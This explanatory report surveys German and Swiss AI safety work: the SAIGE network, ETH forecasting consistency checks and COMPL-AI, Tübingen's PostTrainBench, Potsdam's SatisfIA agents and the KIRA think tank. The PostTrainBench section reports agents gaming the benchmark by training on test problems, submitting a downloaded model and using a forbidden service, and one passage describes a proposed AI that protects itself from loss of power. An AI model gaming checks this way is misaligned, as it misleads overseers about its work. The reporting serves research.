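Aachen also has a group, whose organizers spent a weekend in early 2026 with those from Saarland and SAIGE to work out what local groups need. SAIGE's director wanted to repeat the meeting on a larger scale with the groups in Tübingen and Berlin and a future one in Kassel. She did not mention the Munich group, MAIA (Munich Artificial Intelligence Alignment), which describes itself as a hub for research, coworking and reading. That description is undated and does not show whether the group still meets.

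### Safe AI Germany

SAIGE aims to connect these groups and reach places that have none. Its founder and director is Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician who previously worked at the research institute Epoch AI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models. She decided to start a German organization only in December 2025.

Its main programme is a national version of the Saarland incubator, with one track for technical research and one for governance. Unlike most international programmes, it follows the German university semester. Both students and professionals can apply. Researchers from elsewhere also give participants talks every two weeks.

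SAIGE's best-known figure, 69 applications for 22 places, apparently refers to people who offered to supervise projects, not to students. SAIGE calls them "mentorship applications" and reports that its advisers reviewed the proposed projects. While the call for mentors was still open, Wang reported 22 such applications, and one researcher mentioned having applied "as a mentor". The figure is encouraging because experienced supervisors are usually harder to find than beginners, but it doesn't show how many people wanted to take part as students, how many got in or how many finished.

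A separate Pivot Track supports people in mid-career, with help from organizations that specialize in career changes. It had received 43 applications by the second half of February 2026. Nearly 300 people registered for the online launch event in March.

SAIGE currently gives the new groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg what it calls "basic infrastructure support". More substantial help, such as shared software to reduce local organizers' administrative work and a retreat for them every six months, depends on funding for a second phase. Wang considers Frankfurt a good place for professionals who want to change careers.

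SAIGE was short of money from the start. Wang covered the expenses, and Kempermann agreed to work as a volunteer. The crowdfunding site Manifund lowered the minimum for SAIGE's appeal from $50,000 to $5,000 at Wang's request. Wang was the only full-time member of staff for the first six months. In a comment on SAIGE's funding page, she mentions that a second, Johannes Koch, has since joined, but she doesn't say who pays him.

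Dozens of comments on the same page recommend the project, almost all of them enthusiastically. Many come from friends of Wang's, advisers to SAIGE or people who had agreed to speak or mentor, and several disclose this. Evander Hammer, who coordinated the German rounds of AI Safety Collab, recalls that people had discussed a central organization for Germany many times over the years. He considers SAIGE the best-prepared attempt so far, with "no guarantees of success".

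### A national organization or a European network?

SAIGE argues that Germany has many engineers and scientists but virtually none of them go into AI safety, and that "volatile student initiatives" cannot change this. Students graduate, so a group that depends on two or three of them can disappear within a year. A permanent organization with paid staff could keep the contacts, teaching materials and knowledge of what worked.

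SAIGE cites official statistics that 35 per cent of German master's degrees are in science and technology, compared with 25 per cent in the EU as a whole. This shows that there are many people to recruit, but not that they would want to move into AI safety or that a lack of information is what stops them. Someone with a permanent job at a car manufacturer may know all about AI safety and still not leave that job for a six-month grant.

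Local organizers make a more practical case. Jonathan Mannhart, who runs a local group, writes on SAIGE's funding page that there is often a gap between a reading group and a career change, and that university groups do not appeal to everyone. A 40-year-old engineer, for example, may well not want to spend evenings with undergraduates. Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, adds that a German AI safety day would be hard to arrange without an organization behind it, and that someone should produce material in German. SAIGE has 12 volunteer translators but, according to Wang, needs central staff to use them properly.

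Groups can instead stay independent and share what they need across Europe. According to Gergő's newsletter, in early 2025 ENAIS held a monthly video call for organizers with AI Safety Collab, kept a directory and a map of groups, and looked for people to found new ones. Kairos also provides mentors and grants to local groups, including support for the founder of the Aachen group.

This model has worked fairly well over the past two years. The Zurich group held a conference for more than 200 people with the help of a student association, an international course provider and an American grant. AI Safety Berlin similarly drew on BlueDot Impact, and both the Lausanne group and AI Safety Collab teach from a textbook written in France. None of this required a national organization. SAIGE's incubator began as a project of a student group in Saarbrücken, so at least one volatile initiative produced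 something worth copying.

EA Germany decided to give up most of its support for local groups. SAIGE could likewise find that a new group needs one good conversation and a bit of money, but has little use for shared software.

But a European network cannot give local groups all the help they need. The monthly call in February 2025 was scheduled to last 25 minutes, which is enough to swap news but not to help a group in Nuremberg open a bank account or find a speaker who can explain the subject to German engineers. The Zurich organizers could work so quickly because their city had ETH, several technology companies and an established group. Bonn has fewer of these advantages.

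SAIGE is not obviously more stable than the groups it wants to support. Its own list of risks starts with its dependence on Wang, because the project could collapse if she burned out. When she wrote the list, SAIGE did not yet have a legal form, and founding a registered association had to wait for money. Another listed risk is that participants might not be good enough for the leading research organizations and might go back to ordinary technology jobs, in which case the money would have been wasted. A third is that German engineers associate the word *Sicherheit* with industrial standards and the TÜV, the inspectors who test cars and lifts. SAIGE plans to use this association by talking about reliability engineering first and loss of control later. This might work, but it could also attract people who are interested in reliability engineering rather than loss of control.

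The national-office and city-group models are compatible in practice. ENAIS was looking for founders of both national organizations and city groups, and Gergő has advised Wang since before SAIGE existed. The disagreement is about whether the next €50,000 should go to salaries in one national office or to rooms, travel and small grants for a dozen groups.

To justify the office, SAIGE would have to publish how many people complete the incubator and what they are doing a year later. It defines success generously, counting unpaid work such as giving educational talks, so it should report paid research and policy jobs separately. Supporters of the network would have to show that independent groups survive a change of leaders and reach professionals outside the universities.

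The groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg could provide a reasonable test of whether the national office is worth funding. Many student founders will have graduated by 2028. If these groups still meet then, and similar groups without SAIGE's help have closed, the office will have been worth the money. It will be harder to justify if the groups in Aachen and Saarbrücken are doing just as well with mentors and small grants from abroad.

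## What do safety researchers in Zurich, Berlin and Tübingen work on?

A few academic groups in Zurich, Tübingen and Potsdam, just outside Berlin, do technical research on AI safety. Researchers at ETH Zurich check whether a model's forecasts contradict each other, and others there have turned the EU's AI Act into a set of tests. A group in Tübingen measures how well AI agents can train other AI models. In Potsdam, Jobst Heitzig designs agents that aim for an acceptable range instead of the highest possible score.

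### Zurich: checking forecasts before anyone knows the answer

Florian Tramèr, an assistant professor of computer science at ETH, leads its Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab. The lab says its researchers often attack a system to find out how badly it can behave, and use what they learn to make it safer.

Tramèr is also a co-author of a method that needs no attack. It deals with questions whose answers nobody can check yet. Anyone can verify a model's arithmetic, but a forecast about 2028 remains unverifiable until 2028, and by then a government may have acted on it. Fluri and others had proposed a partial solution in 2023: if a model gives contradictory answers to related questions, at least one answer must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into an automated test with four steps:

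1. They collected yes-or-no questions about real events. Of these, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles.
2. A language model turned the questions into logically related sets, such as a question and its opposite, or two questions together with "both" and "either". It then checked the sets and discarded faulty ones.
3. The forecasting model answered every question in a set separately.
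4. A formula measured how badly the answers violated the rule that connects them.

The ten rules include these three. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. If one event implies another, it can't be more likely than the other. The probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens.

Suppose a model puts the chance that a party wins an election at 50 per cent. Asked separately, it puts the chance that the party does not win at 60 per cent. Paleka and colleagues treat such figures as prices in a betting market and calculate how much a trader could win for certain by exploiting the contradiction. If p is the probability of the event and q the probability of its opposite, the guaranteed profit in dollars is:

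−2 ln(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the two square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives a profit of about 0.01, or one cent. The market pays according to how far the trader moves each price towards the truth. The trader earns the cent by lowering the first price to about 45 per cent and the second to about 55, so that they add up to 100. If the party wins, the trader loses on the first price but gains about a cent more than that on the second, and if the party loses, the reverse happens. If the prices are already consistent, the profit is zero. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches one cent.

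Measuring only how far the sum is from 100 per cent would be easier but less accurate. A model that gives an event 89 per cent and its opposite 1 per cent is also ten points off. The formula scores this at about 0.057, more than five times as bad as the previous example, which makes sense because the difference between 1 and 11 per cent matters much more than that between 50 and 60.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, mostly on 5,000 sets of questions each. They compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores, a standard measure of how far forecasts were from what happened. More consistent models were also more accurate. For some rules, such as the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while for others there was little correlation.

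This is a good result, but it may partly reflect that stronger models do better at both. Another experiment in the paper, in which Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers until they agree, also suggests this. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules they had optimized for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Contradictions are therefore a useful warning, but removing them does not improve a model's forecasts. For example, a model that answers 50 per cent to every question and to its opposite passes the simplest check but gives no useful information.

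The models are also old now. The paper includes 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether the method works over several years. If it does, the method could help with scalable oversight, one of the topics of the Lausanne reading group.

### Zurich: turning the AI Act into tests

ETH and several partners published COMPL-AI in October 2024 to address a more immediate problem. The AI Act requires models to be robust, for example, but engineers cannot test a model directly against the legal text.

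The framework sorts the legal requirements under the EU's seven principles of trustworthy AI, translates them into technical properties, and uses existing benchmarks to measure each one. For robustness, these include the BoolQ Contrast Set, which changes a text slightly so that the correct answer to a question about it also changes, and a test of whether a model keeps following rules it has been given. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), which summarizes the framework, the suite had about 27 benchmarks, and none of the 12 language models tested met all the requirements.

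This result depends on how the researchers interpreted the Act, so it does not show that all 12 models were illegal. They also published the framework nine months before the Code of Practice, which describes how providers can comply. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) acknowledges that providers might do better if they showed regulators documents that are not public. Some existing benchmarks also cover the Act's requirements poorly.

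COMPL-AI mostly covers reliability and trustworthiness, not catastrophic risk. Its published summary has no technical tests under human agency, the principle closest to concerns about losing control of AI. Legal duties concerning catastrophic risks also need to be made measurable, which is probably harder because there is no agreed score for how likely a model is to escape human control.

The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich lists AI regulation, watermarking, privacy and the reliable evaluation of language models among its research subjects. Its six spin-off companies include LatticeFlow, which works on robust machine learning. There is a market for such research because every company that sells AI in the EU has to comply with EU law.

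### Tübingen: can AI agents train other AI models?

Several groups in Tübingen work on safety. Jonas Geiping's group, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen run jointly, has existed since October 2023, according to the Max Planck institute's *Research Overview*. It studies data poisoning (planting manipulated material in a model's training data), watermarks for AI-generated content, and attacks on language models. It also studies whether such models can be made safe at all, and how to define "safe". Another group, COMPASS, works on manipulation, deception, and systems of several interacting agents, according to the ELLIS Institute's *Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems*.

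Maksym Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment group is closest to the concerns of the catastrophic-risk organizations. Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in September 2025. According to the institute's *AI Safety and Alignment*, the group has four doctoral students and its main interest is the alignment of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One of the students, Ben Rank, is joint first author of PostTrainBench, a test published in March 2026 that measures whether such agents can do part of an AI developer's job.

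Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to continue text. It has learned a great deal but often fails to answer a question in a usable form. Post-training then turns it into a helpful assistant. If agents could do this work alone, developers could improve their models much faster, and fewer people would see what was happening at each step. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, therefore gave agents a realistic version of the task:

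1. An agent gets one of four small base models and one of seven tests, such as school mathematics, programming or medical advice. This makes 28 combinations.
2. It has ten hours, one powerful graphics processor and access to the internet. It gets no training data, starter code or advice on how to proceed.
3. It may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or submit a different model.
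4. At the end, it hands in its trained model, which then takes the test. Another language model reviews the agent's work for cheating. If it finds any, the run gets the score of the untrained model.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found public training data and wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test. A training run on about 203,000 examples timed out after nearly six hours, less than half finished. The agent cut the number to 20,000, added a missing configuration file and used the remaining time for another round with 30,000 examples. The final model solved 37.3 per cent of the problems. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent.

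The overall scores are weighted averages across all the combinations:

| | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 |
| Base models shown a few examples, without training | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2 |
| The developers' own post-trained models | 51.1 |

The best agent tripled the base models' score, but showing the base models a few examples of correct answers raised their score to 18.1 per cent without any training. Much of the agents' success therefore came from teaching models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily in this way. Getting from 30 to 50 per cent would probably require more advanced methods, which the agents rarely tried.

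Results also differed greatly between the tests. With Opus 4.6 as the agent, the average score for function calling, in which a model writes a correct command for another program, rose from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent. In competition mathematics, the average was only 5 per cent, about what the base models scored when given examples. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. This comparison favours the agent, which could train the model for a single test, while Google's version also has to chat, reason and refuse dangerous requests.

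Some agents cheated, and in one batch of runs the reviewing model flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it had copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted a finished one from the internet. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but did so at about hour seven. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could take into account.

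They also conclude that more capable agents are more likely to break rules. Their evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6 per cent, and no violations. But the violations matter even without a clear trend, because no one had instructed the agents to cheat or tried to trick them into it. Anyone who leaves an agent to work overnight has to check both the result and how the agent got it.

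The test has other limits. The base models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and real post-training takes thousands of processor hours. The reviewing model can miss violations or report false ones. Some agents ran only once per combination, so small differences in rank are meaningless. But all 28 combinations together cost at most about $840 in computing time, so a university group can repeat the test whenever a new model appears.

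Others have since used the benchmark on newer models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the March scores no longer show what the best agents can do. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by giving agents a more structured way of working, and describes a method for training this skill directly into a model. Researchers who want to automate AI development are thus using a safety group's test to measure their progress. This is hard to avoid with a public benchmark, but keeping it private would have left outsiders dependent on what companies report about their own models.

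### Potsdam: agents that don't maximize

Jobst Heitzig leads a project called SatisfIA at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). According to the project page, the team has about 15 part-time volunteers and is looking for funding.

His starting point is specification gaming, which the Lausanne reading group also covers. Most designs for AI agents give the agent a score and tell it to get the highest score it can. If the score leaves out something important, the agent may sacrifice it for a tiny increase in the score. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* gives two reasons to doubt that anyone can write a score that a very capable system could safely maximize: people don't agree on what is good, and even if they did, they could hardly put it into a formula.

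SatisfIA gives its agents an acceptable range to aim for, which the project calls an aspiration, instead of a quantity to maximize. In the project's example, an AI system that manages the climate would have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output, rather than maximize some complicated function of temperature and income.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, with Heitzig as a co-author, define the idea formally. An agent takes a series of n actions. Each action changes a quantity the user cares about by some amount f, and the total is the sum of these changes:

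τ = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

The user chooses a set A of acceptable values. A policy π, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, fulfils the aspiration if the expected total lies in that set:

E[τ | π] ∈ A

A maximizer would look for the policy with the largest E[τ | π]. If there are several quantities, such as temperature and income, τ is a list of numbers and A is a convex region, so any average of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

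Suppose a robot waters a greenhouse bed twice and can use 4, 9 or 16 litres each time. A robot that maximizes the amount of water uses 16 litres twice and floods the bed with 32. An aspiration-based robot whose user wants a total of 17 to 21 litres proceeds differently:

1. It checks which first actions still allow an acceptable total. All three do, so it can choose among them by other criteria, such as making the smallest mess. Suppose it picks 9 litres.
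2. It subtracts these from the target, which leaves 8 to 12 litres for the second watering.
3. The 9-litre option falls within this range, so the robot chooses it again and finishes with 18 litres.

If the user had asked for exactly 20 litres, the robot would still need 11 after the first watering, and none of the options provides 11. It could then choose 9 litres with probability 5/7 and 16 with probability 2/7, which gives 11 on average. But the bed would get either 18 or 25 litres in total. The guarantee applies only to the average, and a user who can't tolerate 25 litres has to say so. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent should prefer actions whose results vary less.

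The main advantage of the design is that the agent can choose between acceptable actions. It can use this freedom to stay close to what a human would do, or to avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues prove that if the agent's model of the world is correct, an aspiration that is achievable at the start remains achievable until the end.

Heitzig distinguishes this from satisficing, the older idea of stopping once a result is good enough. A satisficer still has a score on which higher is better, but stops early. The greenhouse robot has no such score, and 30 litres would be as wrong as 5.

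SatisfIA uses the term "maximizer" only for an agent that takes a function and searches for the action with the highest value. This answers the objection that every agent is a maximizer because someone can always invent a function afterwards that its behaviour maximizes. SatisfIA replies that such a broad definition would make the word useless. The narrower definition is reasonable because the danger comes from the search for extreme solutions, not from how an observer later describes the agent.

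A harder objection to answer is that an agent might fulfil its modest task by building or hiring another agent that does maximize. The SatisfIA researchers acknowledge this and suggest that a complete rule would also have to forbid causing others to maximize, but they leave the problem outside the project. A company that pays a supplier to get the best price also causes someone to maximize something, and nobody has yet said precisely what such a rule would prohibit.

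The design is also difficult to put into practice because it needs a separate model of the world and a decision rule that programmers have written by hand. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn both together, an architecture SatisfIA explicitly rules out. The doubts about formal specifications that Koch and colleagues reported from Bielefeld also apply here, because the proof does not help if the model of the world leaves out the case that matters. An early version that learned from experience, described in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, did well on simple choices between a few options but fell short in more complex settings. There is no evidence yet that the approach works for anything like a modern AI agent.

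Heitzig writes in the Future of Life Institute's *Jobst Heitzig* that he now works on measuring how much power people have and how AI could take it away. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a person's power by how many different goals the person could reach, and how reliably. Someone who can choose any of eight outcomes and be certain of getting it has a power of log₂ 8, or three bits. The AI system doesn't have to know which outcome the person wants.

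The power of different people does not simply add up, because the formula gives more weight to those who have little. For two people with power I₁ and I₂, and with the setting for inequality at 1, the joint power is:

−log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂))

Two people with three bits each get a joint value of 2. If one has five bits and the other has one, the total is still six bits, but the joint value falls to about 0.9. An AI system that tries to increase this value has a reason not to make a few people very powerful at the expense of everyone else.

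This is a surprising turn for a project whose hypothesis was that nobody should let an AI maximize any function of the state of the world. The new system maximizes only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. It still pursues a score that could leave out something important. Heitzig and Potham argue that such a system would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm and loss of power so it can keep helping people. Critics of powerful AI will want to know what it does when the people who want to switch it off are mistaken. So far the argument rests on mathematics and simplified situations, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

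### Safety community or computer science?

Most of these researchers started outside the movement around catastrophic risk. Tramèr comes from computer security and cryptography, and worked at Google Brain for a year after his doctorate at Stanford, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. Geiping has a background in applied mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, according to Cyber Valley's *Dr. Jonas Geiping*.

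Andriushchenko wrote his doctorate, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, on the robustness of machine learning at EPFL in Lausanne. His slides from September 2025 give the example of an image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a cat but, after a slight change to the picture, labels it a vending machine with 99 per cent confidence (Andriushchenko 2025). He argues that the safeguards of language models are similarly brittle. He now supervises newcomers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*, he was also one of three chapter leads for that report, which the British government commissioned and which appeared in February 2026.

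Heitzig has the closest ties to the safety community. He worked on climate and sustainability until 2023, then switched to AI safety because he was frustrated that extensive research had led to little action and he considers AI safety the most urgent global problem. Some of his volunteers came through AI Safety Camp and SPAR, two programmes for people who want to enter the field. PIK hosts the project, but part-time volunteers cannot replace the doctoral students that Tramèr and Andriushchenko have.

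The number of safety researchers in the region therefore depends on how safety research is defined. If it includes all work on attacks, privacy and reliability, ETH and Tübingen have large groups. Far fewer researchers are mainly concerned with losing control of advanced AI.

Google DeepMind also employs researchers in Zurich, as do OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both opened offices there. It is unclear how many of these researchers work on safety. A company can develop image models in Zurich and keep its safety team in London or San Francisco, so a graduate who wants a safety job at one of these companies may still have to move.

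## What is KIRA, and which other think tanks work on catastrophic AI risk?

KIRA (Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, "centre for AI risks and impacts") is a think tank in Berlin that advises politicians on advanced AI. Daniel Privitera founded it in 2023 and still runs it. It is very small, with donations of no more than €180,000 in 2025, but its staff helped write the first International AI Safety Report and send their proposals directly to the Chancellery. A few other think tanks in Berlin and Switzerland also work on advanced AI, but they address different audiences or cover more subjects.

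### Founding, people and aims

KIRA is a *gemeinnützige Unternehmergesellschaft* (gUG), a limited company with charitable status that a founder can set up with very little capital. KIRA's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2025), its first annual accounts, covers the period from 15 March 2023 and lists capital of €1,500. The title page includes the phrase "Aufklärung über KI Gefahren" (education about the dangers of AI), which may be an earlier name.

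KIRA now describes its purpose more broadly. According to its June 2026 entry in the Lobbyregister, it studies how advanced AI affects society, helps politicians and the public understand the technology, and promotes a constructive debate about opportunities as well as risks. It wants advanced AI systems to be useful, safe and fair.

The entry names three people who lobby for KIRA. Privitera is the managing director. Anton Leicht worked as a research assistant to a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. Philip Fox studied philosophy and economics in Bayreuth, Oxford and Berlin and has a doctorate in philosophy.

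### Donations, spending and staff

In its first nine and a half months, KIRA received €74,500 in donations and earned almost €15,000, nearly all from commercial work that its accounts do not describe. It spent about €35,000 and kept the rest. It paid its managing director €8,000 for the whole period, so probably nobody worked there full-time at a normal salary yet. KIRA's tax advisers prepared the accounts from its own records, without an audit.

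For the next two years, KIRA declared its figures in bands of €10,000. Those for 2024 come from an older entry in the Lobbyregister.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total donations | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| From the GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| From Reinhard Wiesemann | €50,001–60,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
| From Joel Richard | €40,001–50,000 | Not listed |
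| From the Mercator foundation | Not listed | €10,001–20,000 |
| Spending on lobbying | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Lobbying staff (FTE) | 1.20 | 2.25 |

The last two rows cover only interest representation, the register's term for trying to influence parliament or the federal government. A KIRA employee who spends half the week on a scientific report and half on meetings with officials counts as 0.5 FTE. KIRA's total staff and budget are therefore larger than the 2.25 FTE and €120,000 listed. The June 2026 entry includes KIRA's accounts for 2024 but not for 2025, so the register does not yet show its total spending for 2025.

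KIRA's spending on lobbying at least doubled, while the donations it received rose by between 13 and 29 per cent. Part of the increase in lobbying spending may come from a change in classification, since KIRA first listed Fox as a lobbyist in the newer entry.

KIRA has also become dependent on one donor. The GTR Foundation provided between 20 and 29 per cent of KIRA's donations in 2024 and between 61 and 71 per cent in 2025. The entry doesn't give the foundation's country, its directors or the source of its money, which anyone judging KIRA's independence would need to know.

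KIRA named no AI company among its donors and declared no public grants above €10,000. It has to name a donor only if the donor gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total. In 2025 the unnamed donors together gave at most €30,000, so a large donor could have stayed hidden only by giving through one of the three donors KIRA named.

### Articles, submissions and workshops

KIRA's method takes little time or money. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) argued for a national AI security institute. The article appeared on 17 March in a specialist newsletter of the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, and KIRA sent it the same day to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office, and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy. Germany had just elected a new parliament, and the next government had not yet taken office.

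Little in the article suggests that it comes from a group worried about catastrophic risk. Fox and Leicht write that the leading AI nations have begun a race and that Germany is "not even in the stadium". They describe AI as having both civilian and military uses and justify the institute on grounds of national security. They don't mention that people could lose control of an AI system. They also exclude AI's general effects on society from the institute's tasks, although KIRA describes these effects as its own field of study.

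This is probably a sensible tactic, because the Chancellery has officials responsible for national security but none responsible for the survival of humanity. But the argument could also persuade officials that Germany needs to develop AI faster, and many people in AI safety think the race to develop AI is a large part of the danger.

KIRA also takes part in government consultations. It sent the digital ministry *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025), a 36-page study of how much computing capacity Germany needs for AI. The study also went to parliamentary groups, members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four other ministries. Monika Schnitzer, an economist at the University of Munich, chairs the council of experts that assesses the German economy for the government. Her reputation presumably gave KIRA access to policymakers that a young think tank could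 not have gained alone.

The register shows where KIRA sent its papers, but not whether anyone read them. KIRA also says it runs workshops and brings together people from research, politics, business and civil society, but it gives no dates or participant numbers for the workshops.

### The International AI Safety Report

KIRA's most prestigious work is on the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report summarizes the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers and governments can reduce them, but it leaves the choice of policies to governments. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and DFKI described it as preparatory work for the AI Action Summit in Paris two weeks later.

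Privitera was lead writer of that first edition, and Fox was one of its authors. Their short biographies, AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera* and Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*, describe them as "a lead writer" and "a co-author" without specifying the edition. But both men had already listed these roles in the computing study of September 2025, five months before the second edition came out, and that edition had different lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.

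A lead writer has to turn drafts from many specialists into a text they can all accept, including those who think the danger is exaggerated. This work gives someone from a tiny organization unusually good contacts and thorough knowledge of the evidence. However, the report is the work of individuals, and its conclusions are not KIRA's. Privitera was also a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

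### How much computing capacity does Germany need?

The study on computing exists in two versions, a longer submission to the ministry and a 31-page version that KIRA filed in the Lobbyregister (Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera, 2025). The filed version is dated October 2025, although the register lists 21 September as the day KIRA sent it. Both versions contain the same three strategies, with their figures, and the same six main recommendations.

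Fox and colleagues start from the view that AI will soon do a large share of the work in companies and public offices. This requires chips both to train AI models and to run them for users (inference). A country without enough chips will depend on others and fall behind economically.

Germany has less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Fox and colleagues measure capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Germany's best AI supercomputer, Jupiter in Jülich, has about 24,000 of these, while the American company xAI has about 275,000 at one site in Memphis. The German government hopes to get one of the EU's planned "gigafactories", with 100,000 chips. The largest clusters that other countries have announced would be at least 50 times bigger, though some critics in Germany consider the gigafactory too big.

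How much Germany needs depends on what it wants to do with AI. The study gives the government three options for the end of 2028:

| | H100 equivalents | Electrical power | Government support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in key sectors | 850,000 | 0.8 GW | Low tens of billions of euros |
| Use AI in all sectors | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW | Around €50 billion |
| Also train leading models in Germany | 6 million | 5.9 GW | Low hundreds of billions of euros |

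All the projects known in autumn 2025 would bring Germany to at most 225,000. Even the modest option needs almost four times as many.

The first two rows come from a fairly simple calculation:

1. German data centres suitable for AI had a capacity of 1.6 gigawatts in 2025. The study assumes that demand grows by 27 per cent a year, a rate from a McKinsey model for Britain. Four years of growth give 1.6 × 1.27⁴, or about 4.2 gigawatts.
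2. Nvidia's newer B200 chip uses 1,000 watts. With the other hardware (a factor of 2.03) and cooling and other losses (a factor of 1.1), each chip needs 2,233 watts, so 4.2 gigawatts can power about 1.9 million of them.
3. One B200 does the work of 2.27 H100s. Germany's total demand is therefore about 4.3 million H100 equivalents.
4. The first option covers 20 per cent of this demand with data centres in Germany, and the second covers 80 per cent. Foreign cloud services have to supply the rest.

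The weak point is the study's starting figure of 1.6 gigawatts. According to a footnote, these data centres could in principle run AI, but that does not mean they do. The industry association Bitkom (2025) put the capacity of all German data centres at 2.98 gigawatts. Euro Security's *BITKOM* (2025), citing the association's figures, reported that only 0.53 gigawatts of that was for AI. If the calculation starts from 0.53 gigawatts instead, total demand at the end of 2028 comes to 1.4 gigawatts, a third of the study's result.

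The higher figure could still be right. Bitkom forecasts that companies will build 2.02 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, but Fox and colleagues argue that companies will build too little. AI use may also grow much faster than 27 per cent a year. But under the second option, AI alone would need more power by the end of 2028 than all German data centres had in 2025. A government would want better evidence than a British growth rate before it committed tens of billions of euros.

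The estimate for the third option is rougher. It starts with the chips needed to train a leading model in late 2028, between 1.7 and 2.6 million H100 equivalents. Nobody knows how much inference such a country would also need, so Fox and colleagues try shares of 15, 25 and 50 per cent of all computing. The totals range from 2.5 to 9.5 million, and the table gives the midpoint, six million. The low end is below the 3.4 million for the second option, even though the third option is supposed to include everything in the second and more.

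The paper formally leaves the choice to the government but clearly favours the ambitious end. It calls the third option more robust, and the only way for Germany to remain sovereign and competitive if AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Germany could share the cost by training models together with France, Britain or the whole EU.

Most of the recommendations concern speed and money:

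- An office in the Chancellery should coordinate the expansion.
- In "special compute zones", a project would count as approved if the authority did not object within three to six months. Permits in Germany often take two years or more.
- Data centres should get cheaper electricity.
- The state could promise to buy some of the computing capacity.

### Why would a risk think tank want this?

The study lists the risks of doing too little: a weaker economy, a backward civil service, data flowing abroad and talented people leaving. These are concerns any business association could raise, and none is a catastrophic risk.

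Catastrophic risk rarely comes up, and the clearest case is security. Fox and colleagues warn that a foreign state could break into a data centre, steal a model's parameters and use the model for military purposes. They want data centres that run leading models to meet the two highest levels of a security scale from RAND, an American research organization. No data centre meets these levels yet, so they propose that Germany fund the research needed to reach them and become a pioneer. The proposal would reduce a danger that safety researchers take very seriously, and few people in German politics were asking for it.

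Fox and colleagues also write that Germany would develop its own leading models to its own safety standards. A country that trains no such models has to accept the standards of American or Chinese companies. KIRA could therefore argue that computing capacity gives Germany a say in how safe advanced AI is, an argument Fox and colleagues come close to making.

The strangest passage is about superintelligence. Fox and colleagues mention that AI might match humans before 2030, then improve itself and surpass them in every intellectual respect. They cite *AI 2027*, an American scenario with two endings, one of which has AI wiping out humanity, and use it to ask how much change Germany should prepare for. A table then lists the outcome of each option. If Germany trains its own models and AI changes the world as deeply as the invention of farming did, the listed outcome is "growth and sovereignty".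 The table does not include the possibility that nobody controls the systems.

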